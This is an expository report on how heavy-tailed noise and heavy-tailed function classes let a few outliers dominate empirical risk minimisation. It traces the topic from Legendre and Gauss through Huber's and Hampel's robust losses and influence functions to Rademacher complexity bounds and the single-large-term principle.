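# How heavy-tailed noise and heavy-tailed function classes let outliers dominate empirical risk minimisation

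## Fitting by average loss, and what heavy tails are

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing, from a set of candidate functions, the one with the smallest average error on the sample. The most familiar example is least squares, the usual way to fit a straight line to data, and much of machine learning follows the same rule with other functions and other measures of error. The rule relies on the assumption that the average over the sample resembles the average over the whole population, or that "sampling mimics reality", as Mendelson (2014) puts it in *Learning without Concentration for General Loss Functions*.

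That assumption can fail when data have heavy tails, meaning that values very far from the usual range turn up every so often. A few such values can make up much of an average, so the function that minimises the average may depend on those few points more than on all the others. Such data are common. *Empirical Risk Minimization for Heavy-Tailed Losses* (Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi, 2015) gives the example of finance, where Mandelbrot and Fama documented power-law behaviour in asset prices in the early 1960s.

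### Risk, noise and the fitted line

Suppose we want to predict a number Y from a number X, such as the rent of a flat from its floor area. The pair (X, Y) has an unknown distribution, and the data are N independent draws from it. The function class F is the set of candidate predictors, in this case all straight lines f(x) = a + bx. A loss function ℓ assigns a number to each error, so predicting f(X) when the true value is Y gives a loss of ℓ(f(X) − Y). Least squares uses ℓ(t) = t².

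The risk of a line is its expected loss over the whole distribution, E ℓ(f(X) − Y), where E stands for expectation. The best function in the class, f*, is the line with the smallest risk. Finding it directly would take knowledge of the distribution, so ERM works with the sample average instead,

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ),

and selects the line f̂ that makes this average smallest.

The noise is the difference between the best prediction in the class and Y, written ξ = f*(X) − Y. (Many textbooks use the opposite sign, which makes no substantive difference.) The name fits best when Y equals f*(X) plus an independent measurement error, but Mendelson uses it for any distribution, so noise can be large even when every measurement is exact. For example, if Y is exactly X² and the class consists of straight lines, the error of the best line counts as noise, and it is largest where X is most extreme.

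To compare a line f with f*, one subtracts their losses on the same point. The result is the excess loss,

ℓ(f(X) − Y) − ℓ(f*(X) − Y).

The expected excess loss of a line is never negative, because f* has the smallest risk. The fitted line f̂ never has a positive average excess loss over the sample, because it does at least as well as f* there. So if f* is the only best line and ERM selects a different one, that line's average excess loss is zero or below on the sample, while its expected excess loss is above zero. The theory of ERM is largely an effort to show that no line far from f* can have both properties.

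In the prediction problem, "far" refers to the excess risk, which is the risk of f̂ minus the risk of f*. In the estimation problem, it refers to the mean square distance between f̂(X) and f*(X) on a fresh X. The two are equal for the class of all straight lines and the squared loss, but they can differ for other classes and losses.

Either way, the error depends on the sample, and some samples give large errors. A guarantee therefore takes the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a given bound", where δ is the failure probability. With δ = 0.01, the bound may fail on one sample in a hundred. Early statistical work mostly judged an estimator by its mean squared error. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, prefer guarantees stated with δ because the expected error can misrepresent the typical error when the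 error is not concentrated, meaning not reliably close to a single value.

### Moments and the tail index

The moment of order p of a random variable Z is E|Z|^p. The higher the order, the more the far values count, so the list of finite moments is a record of how heavy the tail is. Suppose the probability that |Z| exceeds t falls like t^(−a) for large t. The exponent a is the tail index. Writing the moment as an integral over the tail,

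E|Z|^p = ∫ p t^(p−1) P(|Z| > t) dt,

gives an integrand that behaves like t^(p−1−a), and the integral converges exactly when p is smaller than a. A variable with tail index 3 thus has a finite variance but no finite third moment. A smaller index means a heavier tail.

Sub-Gaussian variables have light tails, which fall at least as fast as those of a normal distribution. Vaswani lists several equivalent definitions in the lecture slides *High Dim Prob & Lin Alg for ML*. One bounds the tail by requiring that P(|Z| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/K²) for some constant K. Another bounds the growth of the moments by requiring that (E|Z|^p)^(1/p) is at most a constant times √p. The moments of a sub-Gaussian variable are therefore all finite and grow slowly with their order. Normal variables and all bounded variables are sub-Gaussian.

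The term "heavy-tailed" has no single settled definition. In *Learning without Concentration*, Mendelson (2014) calls it vague and applies it to functions whose tail probability falls relatively slowly, for example polynomially. Probabilists often mean a tail heavier than every exponential, which includes the log-normal distribution even though all its moments are finite. Statisticians tend to define it by which moments are finite. According to *Quantizing Heavy-tailed Data in Statistical Estimation* (2022), work in the field often assumes only that moments of some small order are bounded. The statisticians' definition is the useful one for ERM, so in this report a heavy-tailed variable is one with finite moments only up to some order.

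### Two variables with the same variance

A comparison makes the difference concrete. Take a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and variance 1, and set beside it a Student t variable with 3 degrees of freedom. The Student distribution is also symmetric and bell-shaped, and its degrees of freedom k determine the weight of its tails. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Student distribution*, its moments exist only for orders below k and its variance is k/(k − 2), which is 3 when k = 3. Dividing by √3 brings the variance down to 1. Call the result T. It has tail index 3, and integrating its density gives an exact formula for the tail:

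P(|T| > x) = 1 − (2/π) [arctan x + x/(1 + x²)].

At x = 5 this is 0.00324, or about 32 draws in every 10,000. For the normal variable, the upper and lower tail bounds in Roch and Sreenivasan's *Lecture 6* (2021) put the expected number beyond 5 standard deviations between 0.0057 and 0.0060 per 10,000 draws. On average, about one in 1.7 million normal draws falls that far out.

| Distance from the mean, in standard deviations | Normal draws beyond it, per 10,000 | Student draws beyond it, per 10,000 |
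|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,173 | 1,817 |
| 2 | 455 | 405 |
| 3 | 27 | 138 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 32 |
| 10 | about 10⁻¹⁹ | 4 |

In the top rows, up to 2 standard deviations, the Student variable has fewer draws outside each limit than the normal variable, so someone who inspected only the bulk of the data would see no reason to worry. But its variance comes disproportionately from rare points. The 32 or so draws beyond 5 standard deviations are a third of one per cent of the sample, yet on average they contribute about a quarter of the sum of squares. For the normal variable, the corresponding share is less than one part in 60,000.

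Larger samples tend to contain more extreme draws. Among 10,000 Student draws, one can be expected to fall more than about 16 standard deviations from the mean. Among 10 million, that threshold rises to about 160. For the normal variable, it rises only from 3.9 to 5.3.

### Heavy-tailed noise and heavy-tailed classes

Heavy tails can enter a regression through the noise ξ, through the functions, or through both. Each function f in a class turns the random input X into a random value f(X), and the class is heavy-tailed if these values, or the differences between them, are. For example, the difference between two straight lines is another line, u + vX. If X has tail index 3, so does every such difference with v ≠ 0, because the slope changes the scale of the tail but not its exponent. Heavy-tailed inputs therefore make the whole class of lines heavy-tailed. If X is normal, every line is sub-Gaussian,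 though still unbounded. As Mendelson observes, linear functions are bounded only if the inputs are, so a theory that assumes bounded functions does not cover even linear regression on normal inputs.

Mendelson's definition of a sub-Gaussian class requires a single constant L that works for the whole class, so it is not enough for each member to be sub-Gaussian. The tail of each difference f − h is measured by the smallest c for which E exp(|f(X) − h(X)|²/c²) ≤ 2, and this c may be at most L times the root mean square of f − h. In high dimensions, this condition can fail badly even for inputs that look harmless. *Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance* (Tajdini, Scarlett and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Let X be a d-dimensional vector with a single non-zero coordinate, equal to 1 or −1, with all 2d possibilities equally likely. The linear function √d · x₁ equals ±√d with probability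 1/d and is zero otherwise, so its root mean square is 1 but its fourth moment is d. With d = 10,000, all its moments are finite, but a sample of 10,000 draws contains on average only one non-zero value, which is 100 or −100.

The noise and the function class can each be light-tailed or heavy-tailed, so theorems need an assumption about each. Tajdini and colleagues allow noise with infinite variance, assuming only that it has a finite moment of some order between 1 and 2, but they assume the inputs have a finite fourth moment. They also note that ordinary least squares does not achieve the best high-probability error bound when the noise is known only to have finite variance.

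The prediction error f(X) − Y is the sum of f(X) − f*(X) and ξ, so a heavy tail in either one normally carries over to the error. Squaring the error makes its tail heavier. Since ξ² > t exactly when |ξ| > √t, noise with tail index a has a square with tail index a/2. For Student noise with 3 degrees of freedom, the squared loss of f* has tail index 1.5, so its expectation is finite but its variance is infinite. ERM averages such losses, and Brownlees and colleagues attribute its poor performance under heavy tails to sample averages being poor estimates of expected values.

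### Genuine draws and corrupted records

A sample can contain an extreme point because the distribution produces such points or because the data were corrupted, for example by a misplaced decimal, a broken sensor or an adversary who altered part of the file. Lugosi and Mendelson name heavy tails and outliers in the data as separate concerns that motivate robust statistics. The tools for handling them overlap, however. For instance, *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (2019) treats heavy-tailed noise as a separate model, with independent errors from a heavy-tailed distribution, and handles it by adapting an estimator first developed for another setting.

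The two problems still require different reasoning. A corrupted record carries no reliable information about the distribution, so the ideal treatment would be to delete it. A genuine draw is part of the distribution and contributes to the risk, so deleting it changes the quantity under study. If rents have a long upper tail, for example, a line fitted without the most expensive flats estimates something other than f*. Genuine far points also arrive independently and become rarer at a definite rate, such as t^(−a), whereas theorists of corruption may assume an adversary who sees the whole sample and then places a fixed share of the points wherever they do the most harm.

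Below, "outlier" means a genuine draw that lies far from where most draws fall. Mendelson attributes the trouble such points cause to the combination of heavy tails, which make them misleading, and a fast-growing loss, which gives them a large effect on ERM. *Learning bounded subsets of L_p* (2020) describes a typical heavy-tailed sample as one with many outliers, "confusing" ERM.

### Moving the average and moving the fit

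A point can dominate the average loss without changing the fitted function. Suppose we fit lines through the origin, f(x) = bx, to 100 points that lie exactly on y = x, each with x equal to 1 or −1. We then add a point that is 100 above or below the line y = x. Whatever the point's x-value, the squared loss of y = x on it is 10,000, which raises that line's average loss from 0 to about 99.

If the new point is at x = 0, with y = 100, the least-squares slope stays at 1, because every line through the origin predicts 0 there and has the same loss. If the point is at x = 1, with y = 101, the slope rises to 1.99, and at x = 10, with y = 110, it rises to 6. The line y = x has the same average loss in all three cases. ERM only compares functions, so any loss that a far point adds equally to all of them cancels, and only the excess loss affects the fit.

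Researchers on this subject have mostly tried to answer two questions: when a few points can determine the average loss, and when those points also change the function that minimises it.

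## How the growth of a loss sets the pull of one point, 1805–1974

Whether a far point changes the fitted function depends on the slope of its loss, which is how fast the loss changes as the function moves. Astronomers and surveyors encountered this effect long before they had a theory for it, because their measurements often included a few that disagreed badly with the rest.

### Least squares and its early rivals

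In the 1750s Roger Boscovich used ten figures to compute how much the Earth is flattened at the poles. The mean of all ten gave 1/255, and the mean without the two most discordant figures gave 1/195. Neither result satisfied him. In 1760, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Legendre, Adrien-Marie*, he proposed minimising the sum of the absolute errors, subject to a constraint on their total. This was an early form of least absolute deviations. In 1786 Laplace suggested minimising the largest absolute error instead.

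Legendre published least squares in 1805, in an appendix to a book on the orbits of comets. In *On the Method of Least Squares*, he recommended it because it sets up "a sort of equilibrium" among the errors and prevents the extremes "from exerting an undue influence". He wanted to keep the largest errors small, and squaring does that. But the only way to shrink the error on a far point is to move the fit towards it, so far points disturb least squares much more than they disturb least absolute deviations. Legendre handled bad observations separately, by fitting once, discarding the equations whose errors looked "too large to be admissible", and solving again.

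In 1809 Gauss justified least squares by assuming that the arithmetic mean of repeated observations is the most probable value of the quantity observed. *The Method of Least Squares*, a survey of such proofs, explains that only the normal distribution of errors agrees with this assumption, and that least squares follows from that distribution. More generally, if independent errors have a density proportional to exp(−ℓ(t)), the density of the whole sample is proportional to exp(−Σ ℓ(errorᵢ)), so the most probable fit is the one with the smallest total loss. A normal density gives the squared loss, and a density proportional to exp(−|t|) gives the absolute loss.

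Gauss's argument depends on the assumption that errors are normal, and in 1838 Bessel gave concrete examples in which they are not. Laplace's argument needed only a large number of observations, but it fails for the Cauchy distribution, whose tail index is 1. In 1823 Gauss postulated that the importance of an error grows as its square, and critics accused him of begging the question.

### The minimiser as a balance of pulls

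Legendre's "equilibrium" has an exact form that holds for other losses as well. Take linear predictors f(x) = ⟨b, x⟩ = b₁x₁ + … + b_d x_d, and write rᵢ = ⟨b, Xᵢ⟩ − Yᵢ for the residual, the error of the fit on point i. Now increase one coefficient, b_j, by a small amount h. The residual on point i changes by h times the j-th coordinate of Xᵢ, so its loss changes by about h ℓ′(rᵢ) Xᵢⱼ. At a minimum these changes add up to zero, because otherwise a small step one way or the other would lower the total loss. Collecting the equations for all d coefficients gives

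Σᵢ ℓ′(rᵢ) Xᵢ = 0.

Each point contributes one vector to this sum, which acts as a pull on the coefficients. Its strength is the size of the loss's slope at the residual times the size of the input. At the fitted coefficients, the pulls cancel. For the squared loss, the slope at residual t is 2t, and the condition becomes Legendre's rule for calculation, which consists of multiplying each error by the coefficient of the unknown and setting the sum of the products to zero. For any convex loss, whose slope never decreases as t increases, every solution of the equation is a minimiser.

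The absolute loss has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1. A point with zero residual can therefore exert whatever pull between those values balances the pulls of the other points.

Two other losses will be useful for comparison. Peter Huber introduced one of them in 1964. The Huber loss is quadratic up to a threshold γ and linear beyond it:

ℓ(t) = t²/2 for |t| ≤ γ, and ℓ(t) = γ|t| − γ²/2 for |t| > γ.

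Its slope equals t when t is between −γ and γ, and stays at ±γ outside that range. The other, ℓ(t) = 2 ln cosh(t/2), comes from logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Its slope, tanh(t/2), levels off smoothly at ±1.

### Nine observations at 0 and one at 100

Suppose nine observations equal 0, one equals 100, and we fit a single constant c. The input is then always 1, so only the slopes matter, and for c between 0 and 100 the balance is

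9 ℓ′(c) = ℓ′(100 − c).

For the squared loss this gives 9c = 100 − c, so c = 10, the mean. For the Huber loss with γ = 1, the far observation pulls with strength 1 and the nine others with strength 9c, so c = 1/9. For the logistic loss the far pull is again 1 to many decimal places, and 9 tanh(c/2) = 1 gives c = ln 1.25 ≈ 0.22. Under the absolute loss, the nine observations at 0 can together resist any pull up to 9. The far one pulls with strength 1, so c stays at 0. For a power p above 1, the balance 9c^(p−1) = (100 − c)^(p−1) has the solution

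c = 100 / (1 + 9^(1/(p−1))).

| Loss | Slope for a large residual t | Fitted constant, far observation at 100 | Fitted constant, far observation at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Huber, γ = 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Logistic | close to 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Power 1.5 | 1.5 √t | 1.2 | 12 |
| Squared | 2t | 10 | 100 |
| Fourth power | 4t³ | 32.5 | 325 |
| Power p, as p grows | p t^(p−1) | tends to 50 | tends to 500 |

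As the power grows, 9^(1/(p−1)) tends to 1 and the fitted constant tends to 50, halfway between the extremes. This limit is Laplace's rule of 1786, which minimises the largest error and gives the same fit whether there are nine observations at 0 or nine thousand. The last column shows the effect of a bounded slope. Moving the far observation ten times further away leaves the fit unchanged, to the precision shown, for the losses in the top three rows and multiplies it by ten for all the others.

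Real data show a milder version of the same pattern. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, reanalysed ten differences in extra sleep under two drugs, which "Student" had used in 1908 to illustrate his t-test and many textbooks had since copied as an example of normal data. Nine of the values lie between 0 and 2.4, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean is 1.58, the median is 1.30, and a variant of Huber's estimator gives 1.38. Without the 4.6, the mean drops to 1.24. Hampel's 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 0.70 to 2.46, about twice as long as his interval for a mean that leaves out the two lowest and two highest values.

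### Shares of the loss in the Student example

With a whole distribution in place of ten numbers, the same comparison shows how much of the expected loss comes from far points. Take again the scaled Student variable T, whose density is 2/(π(1 + x²)²), and the 0.32% of its draws that lie beyond 5 standard deviations. For the absolute loss, the share of the expected loss from those draws is

∫₅^∞ x/(1 + x²)² dx ÷ ∫₀^∞ x/(1 + x²)² dx = (1/52) ÷ (1/2) = 1/26,

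or about 3.8%. (The constant 2/π and the factor 2 for the two tails cancel.) For the squared loss, the numerator of the integrand becomes x², whose integral from 0 to a is ½[arctan a − a/(1 + a²)]. Over the whole half-line this comes to π/4, which gives the share of about a quarter mentioned earlier:

1 − (2/π)[arctan 5 − 5/26] ≈ 0.25.

For the fourth power, the integrand x⁴/(1 + x²)² tends to 1 as x grows. The integral diverges and the expected loss is infinite.

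These figures describe the average loss, but the fit depends on the pulls. In a symmetric distribution, the pulls from the two sides cancel on average. A chance imbalance between them moves the fit in a particular sample, and the variance of that imbalance is proportional to E ℓ′(ξ)². For the squared loss, ℓ′(ξ)² is proportional to ξ², so the same 0.32% of draws also account for 25% of this variance. They account for 0.9% under the Huber loss with γ = 1, and for 0.32% under the absolute loss, whose squared slope is always 1. For the fourth power, the variance involves the sixth moment and is infinite.

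### From rejection rules to a theory

For more than a century after Gauss, most analysts dealt with discordant observations by judgement or by a formal rule for discarding some of them. John Tukey's 1960 paper on contaminated distributions shifted attention from the observations to the statistical procedures. According to Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, Tukey was apparently the first to recognise how sensitive some conventional procedures are to seemingly minor departures from their assumptions. Tukey argued that gross departures get noticed, so the practical danger lies in those that are "indetectable or barely detectable".

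Tukey's model draws each observation from a standard normal distribution with probability 1 − η, and otherwise from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation. Hampel's survey gives the efficiency of each estimator, which is the smallest achievable variance in large samples divided by the estimator's variance. At η = 0.1 the mean is about 70% efficient. A mean that drops the lowest 6% and highest 6% of observations stays above about 95% efficiency for every η from 0 to 0.1.

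Estimates of spread are even more sensitive to outliers. In 1920 Fisher defended the standard deviation against the mean absolute deviation, which is only 88% as efficient for exactly normal data. In Tukey's model, contaminating 18 observations in 10,000 (η = 0.0018) is enough to make the mean absolute deviation more efficient, and most of those 18 would look ordinary.

In 1964 Huber turned such comparisons into an optimisation problem. He considered M-estimators, which minimise a sum Σ ℓ(θ − Yᵢ) over θ and so amount to ERM over constants. The M stands for maximum likelihood, which is the special case where exp(−ℓ) is proportional to the true density. For symmetric noise and a smooth enough loss, the variance of the estimate in a large sample is approximately

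(1/N) · E ℓ′(ξ)² / (E ℓ″(ξ))².

The numerator is the variance of the pulls, and the denominator measures how quickly the balance responds when θ moves.

Huber assumed that the noise is normal with probability 1 − η and otherwise follows an arbitrary symmetric distribution. He found that the Huber loss, with γ depending on η, minimises the largest possible value of this variance. With normal noise of variance 1, γ = 1.5 corresponds to about 4% contamination and γ = 1 to about 14%. Later literature instead ties γ to the noise level and the sample size. The worst distribution for this problem is normal in the middle and exponential in the tails, so its tails are lighter than those of any Student variable. Extremely distant points do less harm than one might expect because the bounded slope of the loss already limits their influence.

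The variance formula also applies to the Student example, where the noise is not a contaminated normal. Multiplied by N, the variance is 1 for the mean, π²/16 ≈ 0.62 for the median and 0.54 for the Huber loss with γ = 1. The smallest achievable value is 0.50. The mean therefore requires about 84% more observations than the Huber estimate for the same precision.

Statisticians disagreed about whether such noise was realistic. When Huber, Tukey, Hampel and others compared about 68 estimators by simulation at Princeton in 1970–1971, Tukey resisted including the Student distribution with 3 degrees of freedom because he thought it was too close to normal to be worth including. A few months later, a senior statistician told Huber that its tails were too long to be of practical interest. Hampel cites Harold Jeffreys, who analysed nine long series of careful measurements and found that the errors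 resembled Student variables with about 5 to 9 degrees of freedom. The mean is 80% to 93% efficient for such errors.

Huber's criterion has two limits for the study of ERM. First, it compares variances as the sample grows, whereas Catoni (2009), in *High confidence estimates of the mean of heavy-tailed real random variables*, bounds the error at a fixed sample size and a given failure probability. Second, it relies on symmetry. Jaeckel (1971) notes in *Robust Estimates of Location* that theoretical work usually took the centre of a symmetric distribution as the quantity to estimate. Under skewed noise, a Huber fit generally estimates something other than the mean.

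Hampel concedes that for quantities such as incomes, the far values are real and one wants to know the expected value. If a distribution takes the value 100 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, its mean is 10, and the constant of 0.11 fitted with the Huber loss is a poor estimate of that mean. For such cases he advises researchers to treat the tails with great care and otherwise to "hope and pray".

### The influence function

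Hampel's own contribution was a way to compute the pull of one point for almost any estimator. He introduced it in his 1968 dissertation and developed it in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974). Let θ(F) be the value that an estimator gives for a whole distribution F. Mix into F a small share η of a distribution Δₓ that puts all its weight on the single value x. The influence function is the rate at which the estimate moves:

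IF(x) = lim_{η→0} [θ((1 − η)F + ηΔₓ) − θ(F)] / η.

For an M-estimator of a constant, the balance of pulls under the mixture is

(1 − η) E ℓ′(θ − Y) + η ℓ′(θ − x) = 0.

Differentiating at η = 0, where E ℓ′(θ − Y) = 0, gives

IF(x) = ℓ′(x − θ) / E ℓ″(Y − θ).

The influence function therefore has the same shape as the slope of the loss. Hampel calls its largest absolute value the gross-error sensitivity. This sensitivity is infinite for the mean, whose influence function is x − θ, and finite for the Huber loss.

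To check the formula against the ten observations, we start with every point at 0 and replace a share of 0.1 with points at 100. The predicted shift is 0.1 times the influence, which gives 10 for the squared loss, 0.1 for the Huber loss and 0.2 for the logistic loss, compared with exact values of 10, 0.11 and 0.22. The logistic loss has half the curvature of the Huber loss at 0, so the nine observations there pull back only half as strongly. The formula fails for the fourth power, which has zero curvature at 0, because even a tiny share of far points produces a shift out of proportion to that share.

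Around 1970 Tukey proposed a version for finite samples, the sensitivity curve. Its value at x is the change in the estimate from adding one observation x to the sample, multiplied by the new sample size.

### Leverage points

In regression, the pull of a point is ℓ′(rᵢ)Xᵢ, so a large input can make it arbitrarily strong even if the slope ℓ′ never exceeds 1. Statisticians call a point with an extreme input a leverage point. Hampel describes the influence of a point as the product of an effect of its residual and an "influence of position", and warns that limiting the residual part alone would not be enough.

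We fit a line through the origin to the same 100 points on y = x, each with x equal to 1 or −1, but this time we add one point on the horizontal axis, at (x, 0). A line that follows the majority should have slope 1.

| Position of the added point | Slope, absolute loss | Slope, Huber loss with γ = 1 | Slope, squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| x = 50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
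| x = 1,000 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Under the absolute loss, the hundred points have a combined pull of at most 100. The added point's pull equals its x-value, so the line does not move at x = 50 and passes through the added point at x = 1,000. In that last row, the Huber and squared losses give exactly the same line because every point lies in the quadratic part of the Huber loss. The added point has a residual of only 0.1, and the others have residuals just below 1.

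Looking at the residuals would not help either, because the added point has the smallest residual. Legendre's rule of discarding the largest errors would therefore remove the wrong points. Loh's lecture notes on robust statistics raise the same objection to cleaning data before fitting, since outliers may be hard to recognise without a fit that is already somewhat robust.

Hampel proposed limiting the influence of a point's position as well. One way is to multiply each loss by a weight that depends on the input, such as 1/|x| for |x| > 1. With this weight and the Huber loss, the point at x = 1,000 has a pull of at most 1, and the slope returns to 0.99. The total loss is still convex because each weight is a fixed positive number.

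A leverage point may be the most informative one in the sample, as in Hampel's example of a single astronomical observation from antiquity among many modern ones. If the added point had been at (1,000, 1,000), with the same independent noise as the rest, least squares would have determined the slope about 100 times more precisely with it than without it. Downweighting it would lose most of that gain. The weights also change the risk that the fit minimises, so if no line is exactly right, the best line under the weights may differ from f*.

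Statisticians continued to argue about when to limit leverage. In a comment with a co-author, Welsch (1983) objected that Huber's analysis allowed for gross errors in Y but assumed there were none in the inputs.

### Losses whose slope falls back to zero

Another remedy is to use a redescending loss, whose slope falls back to zero for large enough residuals. In Hampel's design "25A", the slope rises in a straight line up to 2.5 units, stays constant up to 4.5, and then falls gradually to zero at 9.5, beyond which points have no influence. One unit is the median distance of the observations from their median. On the sleep data this estimator gives 1.29.

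In the Princeton simulations, redescending estimators beat the Huber type when the data contained very distant outliers. Simple rejection rules did about as well when the outliers were clearly separated from the other data, but much worse than many robust estimators when the distribution had only slightly more weight in its flanks than a normal one. Tukey's biweight is probably the best-known redescending loss today, though Huber considers it inferior to Hampel's designs because its slope falls too steeply.

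A convex loss's pull on a point cannot weaken as the point moves farther from the fit, because the slope of a convex function never decreases. The weakest pull that convexity allows on far points is therefore a constant one, as in the Huber and absolute losses.

When a loss is not convex, the pulls can balance at several values of c, some of which are poor estimates. The maximum-likelihood loss for the Student example, 2 ln(1 + t²), is not convex. Its slope, 4t/(1 + t²), peaks at t = 1 and has fallen to 0.04 at t = 100. For nine observations at 0 and one at 100, the total loss is lowest at c ≈ 0.001, which is closer to 0 than the Huber fit. But it also has a local minimum at c ≈ 99.9, and an algorithm that moves downhill from c = 95 will stop there, next to the outlier.

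The leverage example has the same problem. With the point at (1,000, 0), the loss has one local minimum at a slope of 0.99 and another very close to 0. The total loss is about five times lower at 0.99, but a search that starts from the least-squares line will find the minimum near 0. Starting from the median would have worked for the ten observations, but starting from the least-absolute-deviations line fails in the regression because that line also has slope 0.

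Much of the later theory of ERM avoids the difficulty by assuming that the loss is convex. Mendelson, for instance, includes convexity in his definition of a loss, so his theorems do not cover redescending losses.

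## When averages concentrate and when one point decides them, 1971–2012

The balance of pulls describes a fit once the sample is known. Predicting how good the fit is likely to be before seeing the sample requires a bound on the gap between sample averages and expectations. The classical theory bounds the largest such gap over a whole class of functions. A bound for one function at a time is not enough, because ERM chooses its function after seeing the data and tends to pick one whose average loss on the sample is lower than its expected loss.

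### From events to classes of functions

In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis gave conditions under which the observed frequencies of events approach their probabilities for all events in a class at once. An event's indicator function takes only the values 0 and 1, so extreme values could not arise. Their measure of the size of a class, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, ignores the distribution of the data. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson wrote in *Local Rademacher complexities* (2005) that such distribution-free measures typically give conservative estimates.

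In the early 2000s several groups turned to a measure that does depend on the distribution. Attach to each sample point an independent random sign εᵢ, equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The Rademacher average of a class is

E sup_f (1/N) Σᵢ εᵢ f(Xᵢ),

where "sup" means the largest value over the class. For a single function it is zero. It grows with the richness of the class, because a rich class contains some function that happens to match almost any pattern of signs, and such a class can match noise equally well.

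Bartlett and colleagues objected that this average counts functions that ERM is unlikely to choose. As a result, the best error rate it can give is of order 1/√N, even when ERM does better. Their local version takes the largest value only over functions close to a function of interest, such as f*. This improves the rate because, near f*, the variance of the excess loss is at most a constant times its expectation. The excess losses of functions almost as good as f* therefore fluctuate very little, so a sample gives a more precise comparison between those functions and f*.

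### The three steps of the classical method

Mendelson sets out the standard proof in an appendix. It assumes the Bernstein condition, which says that the mean square of f − f* is at most B times the expected excess loss of f (B = 1 for the squared loss and a convex class). Functions whose root mean square distance from f* is about r therefore have an expected excess loss of at least about r²/B. If the average excess loss of every such function is within r²/(2B) of its expectation, all these averages are positive, and ERM cannot choose any of the functions. The rest of the proof shows, in three steps, that the averages are likely to be this close to their expectations.

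Symmetrisation removes the unknown expectations. If we compare the sample with a second, independent one, swapping the i-th points of the two samples changes nothing about their joint distribution, so we can multiply each difference by a random sign. In the version by Giné and Zinn (1984), the probability that some average excess loss is off by u or more is at most twice the probability that

sup_f |(1/N) Σᵢ εᵢ · (excess loss of f on point i)| ≥ u/4.

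This requires u to be at least 4σ/√N, where σ is the largest root mean square of an excess loss in the group. Finite variance is enough for this step, without bounded functions or a Lipschitz loss, which is a loss whose slope stays below a fixed constant.

Contraction then removes the loss. The excess loss on point i is ℓ(ξᵢ + (f − f*)(Xᵢ)) − ℓ(ξᵢ). If the slope of ℓ is at most Λ at every error that can occur, this difference is at most Λ|(f − f*)(Xᵢ)|. The contraction theorem lets us replace the excess loss with f − f*, with an extra factor of Λ and a factor of 2 in the probability. This step requires a Lipschitz loss, and the squared loss, whose slope is 2t, qualifies only if all errors are bounded. After contraction, the noise affects the final bound only through Λ, so a problem with almost no noise gets the same guarantee as a noisy one with the same range.

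Talagrand's inequality supplies the probability. In the form due to Bousquet, it states that for a class H of functions with root mean square at most σ and absolute value at most b, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−s),

sup_h |(1/N) Σᵢ εᵢ h(Xᵢ)| ≤ C ( E sup_h |(1/N) Σᵢ εᵢ h(Xᵢ)| + σ√(s/N) + b s/N ),

where C is a universal constant. The middle term is what a normal variable would give. The last term covers the largest contribution that single points can make, and it is infinite if the functions are unbounded.

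Linear functions of d inputs show how the pieces combine. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance 1, so that the root mean square of ⟨v, X⟩ is the length of v. For vectors of length at most r, the largest signed average is r times the length of (1/N) Σᵢ εᵢXᵢ. The mean square of that length is d/N, so the expected largest signed average is at most r√(d/N). After contraction, the fluctuations of the excess loss are of order Λr√(d/N), while its expectation is at least r²/B. The expectation is larger than the fluctuations once r exceeds a multiple of BΛ√(d/N), so the excess risk of ERM is of order BΛ²d/N, plus a term of order BΛ² ln(1/δ)/N for the failure probability δ. A global argument with r fixed gives a rate of √(d/N). With d = 10 and N = 10,000, d/N is 0.001 and √(d/N) is about 0.03.

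### Normal noise is already too much

If the functions and Y all take values in [−1, 1], the errors lie in [−2, 2] and the squared loss has Λ = 4. Mendelson points out that this covers little. Most textbook regression uses the model Y = ⟨b*, X⟩ + W, with W standard normal and independent of X. In this model Y is unbounded, and the squared loss has no largest slope over the errors that can occur. Either fact means the theorem doesn't apply, even if the inputs are bounded. Normal inputs alone also prevent it from applying, as noted earlier.

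One could try to save the argument by basing Λ on the largest error likely in a sample of size N. For normal errors this grows like √(2 ln N), so Λ² adds only a factor of order ln N to the bound. For the Student variable with 3 degrees of freedom it grows like N^(1/3), so Λ² grows like N^(2/3) and the bound BΛ²d/N shrinks only like d/N^(1/3). Going from 10,000 observations to 10 million then reduces the bound by a factor of 10 instead of 1,000.

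Another relaxation assumes an envelope, a single function H(x) that is at least |f(x)| for every f in the class and has enough finite moments. Mendelson argues that this hardly goes beyond the bounded case, because the functions can be large only where H is large, so it suffices to control H there and truncate. He adds that two-sided bounds of the classical kind require class members with rapidly decaying tails, whatever the proof.

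### A large sum usually contains one large draw

Whether a large sum of independent draws comes from many small excesses or from one large draw depends on the tail of the distribution. Let I(t) = −ln P(Z > t), which is larger when a draw above t is less likely. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so their values of I add. For a standard normal variable, I(t) is about t²/2. If N draws share a total of x equally, their values of I add up to N(x/N)²/2 = x²/(2N), whereas a single draw that supplies all of x has a value of x²/2. The shared total is N times smaller, so a large sum of normal draws normally consists of many small excesses. For a heavy-tailed variable with tail index a, I(t) is about a ln t. One draw of size x then has a value of a ln x, while two draws of size x/2 have a total of 2a ln(x/2), nearly twice as much, so a large sum is most likely to come from one large draw.

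For mean-zero draws with tail index a, this gives the single-large-term principle:

P(Z₁ + … + Z_N > x) ≈ N P(Z > x) when x is large enough.

The right-hand side is also approximately the probability that the largest draw exceeds x. The proof in *Quantitative bounds for large deviations of heavy tailed random variables* (2022) sorts samples by the size of their largest draw, and the leading term comes from samples in which that draw is nearly as large as the whole sum.

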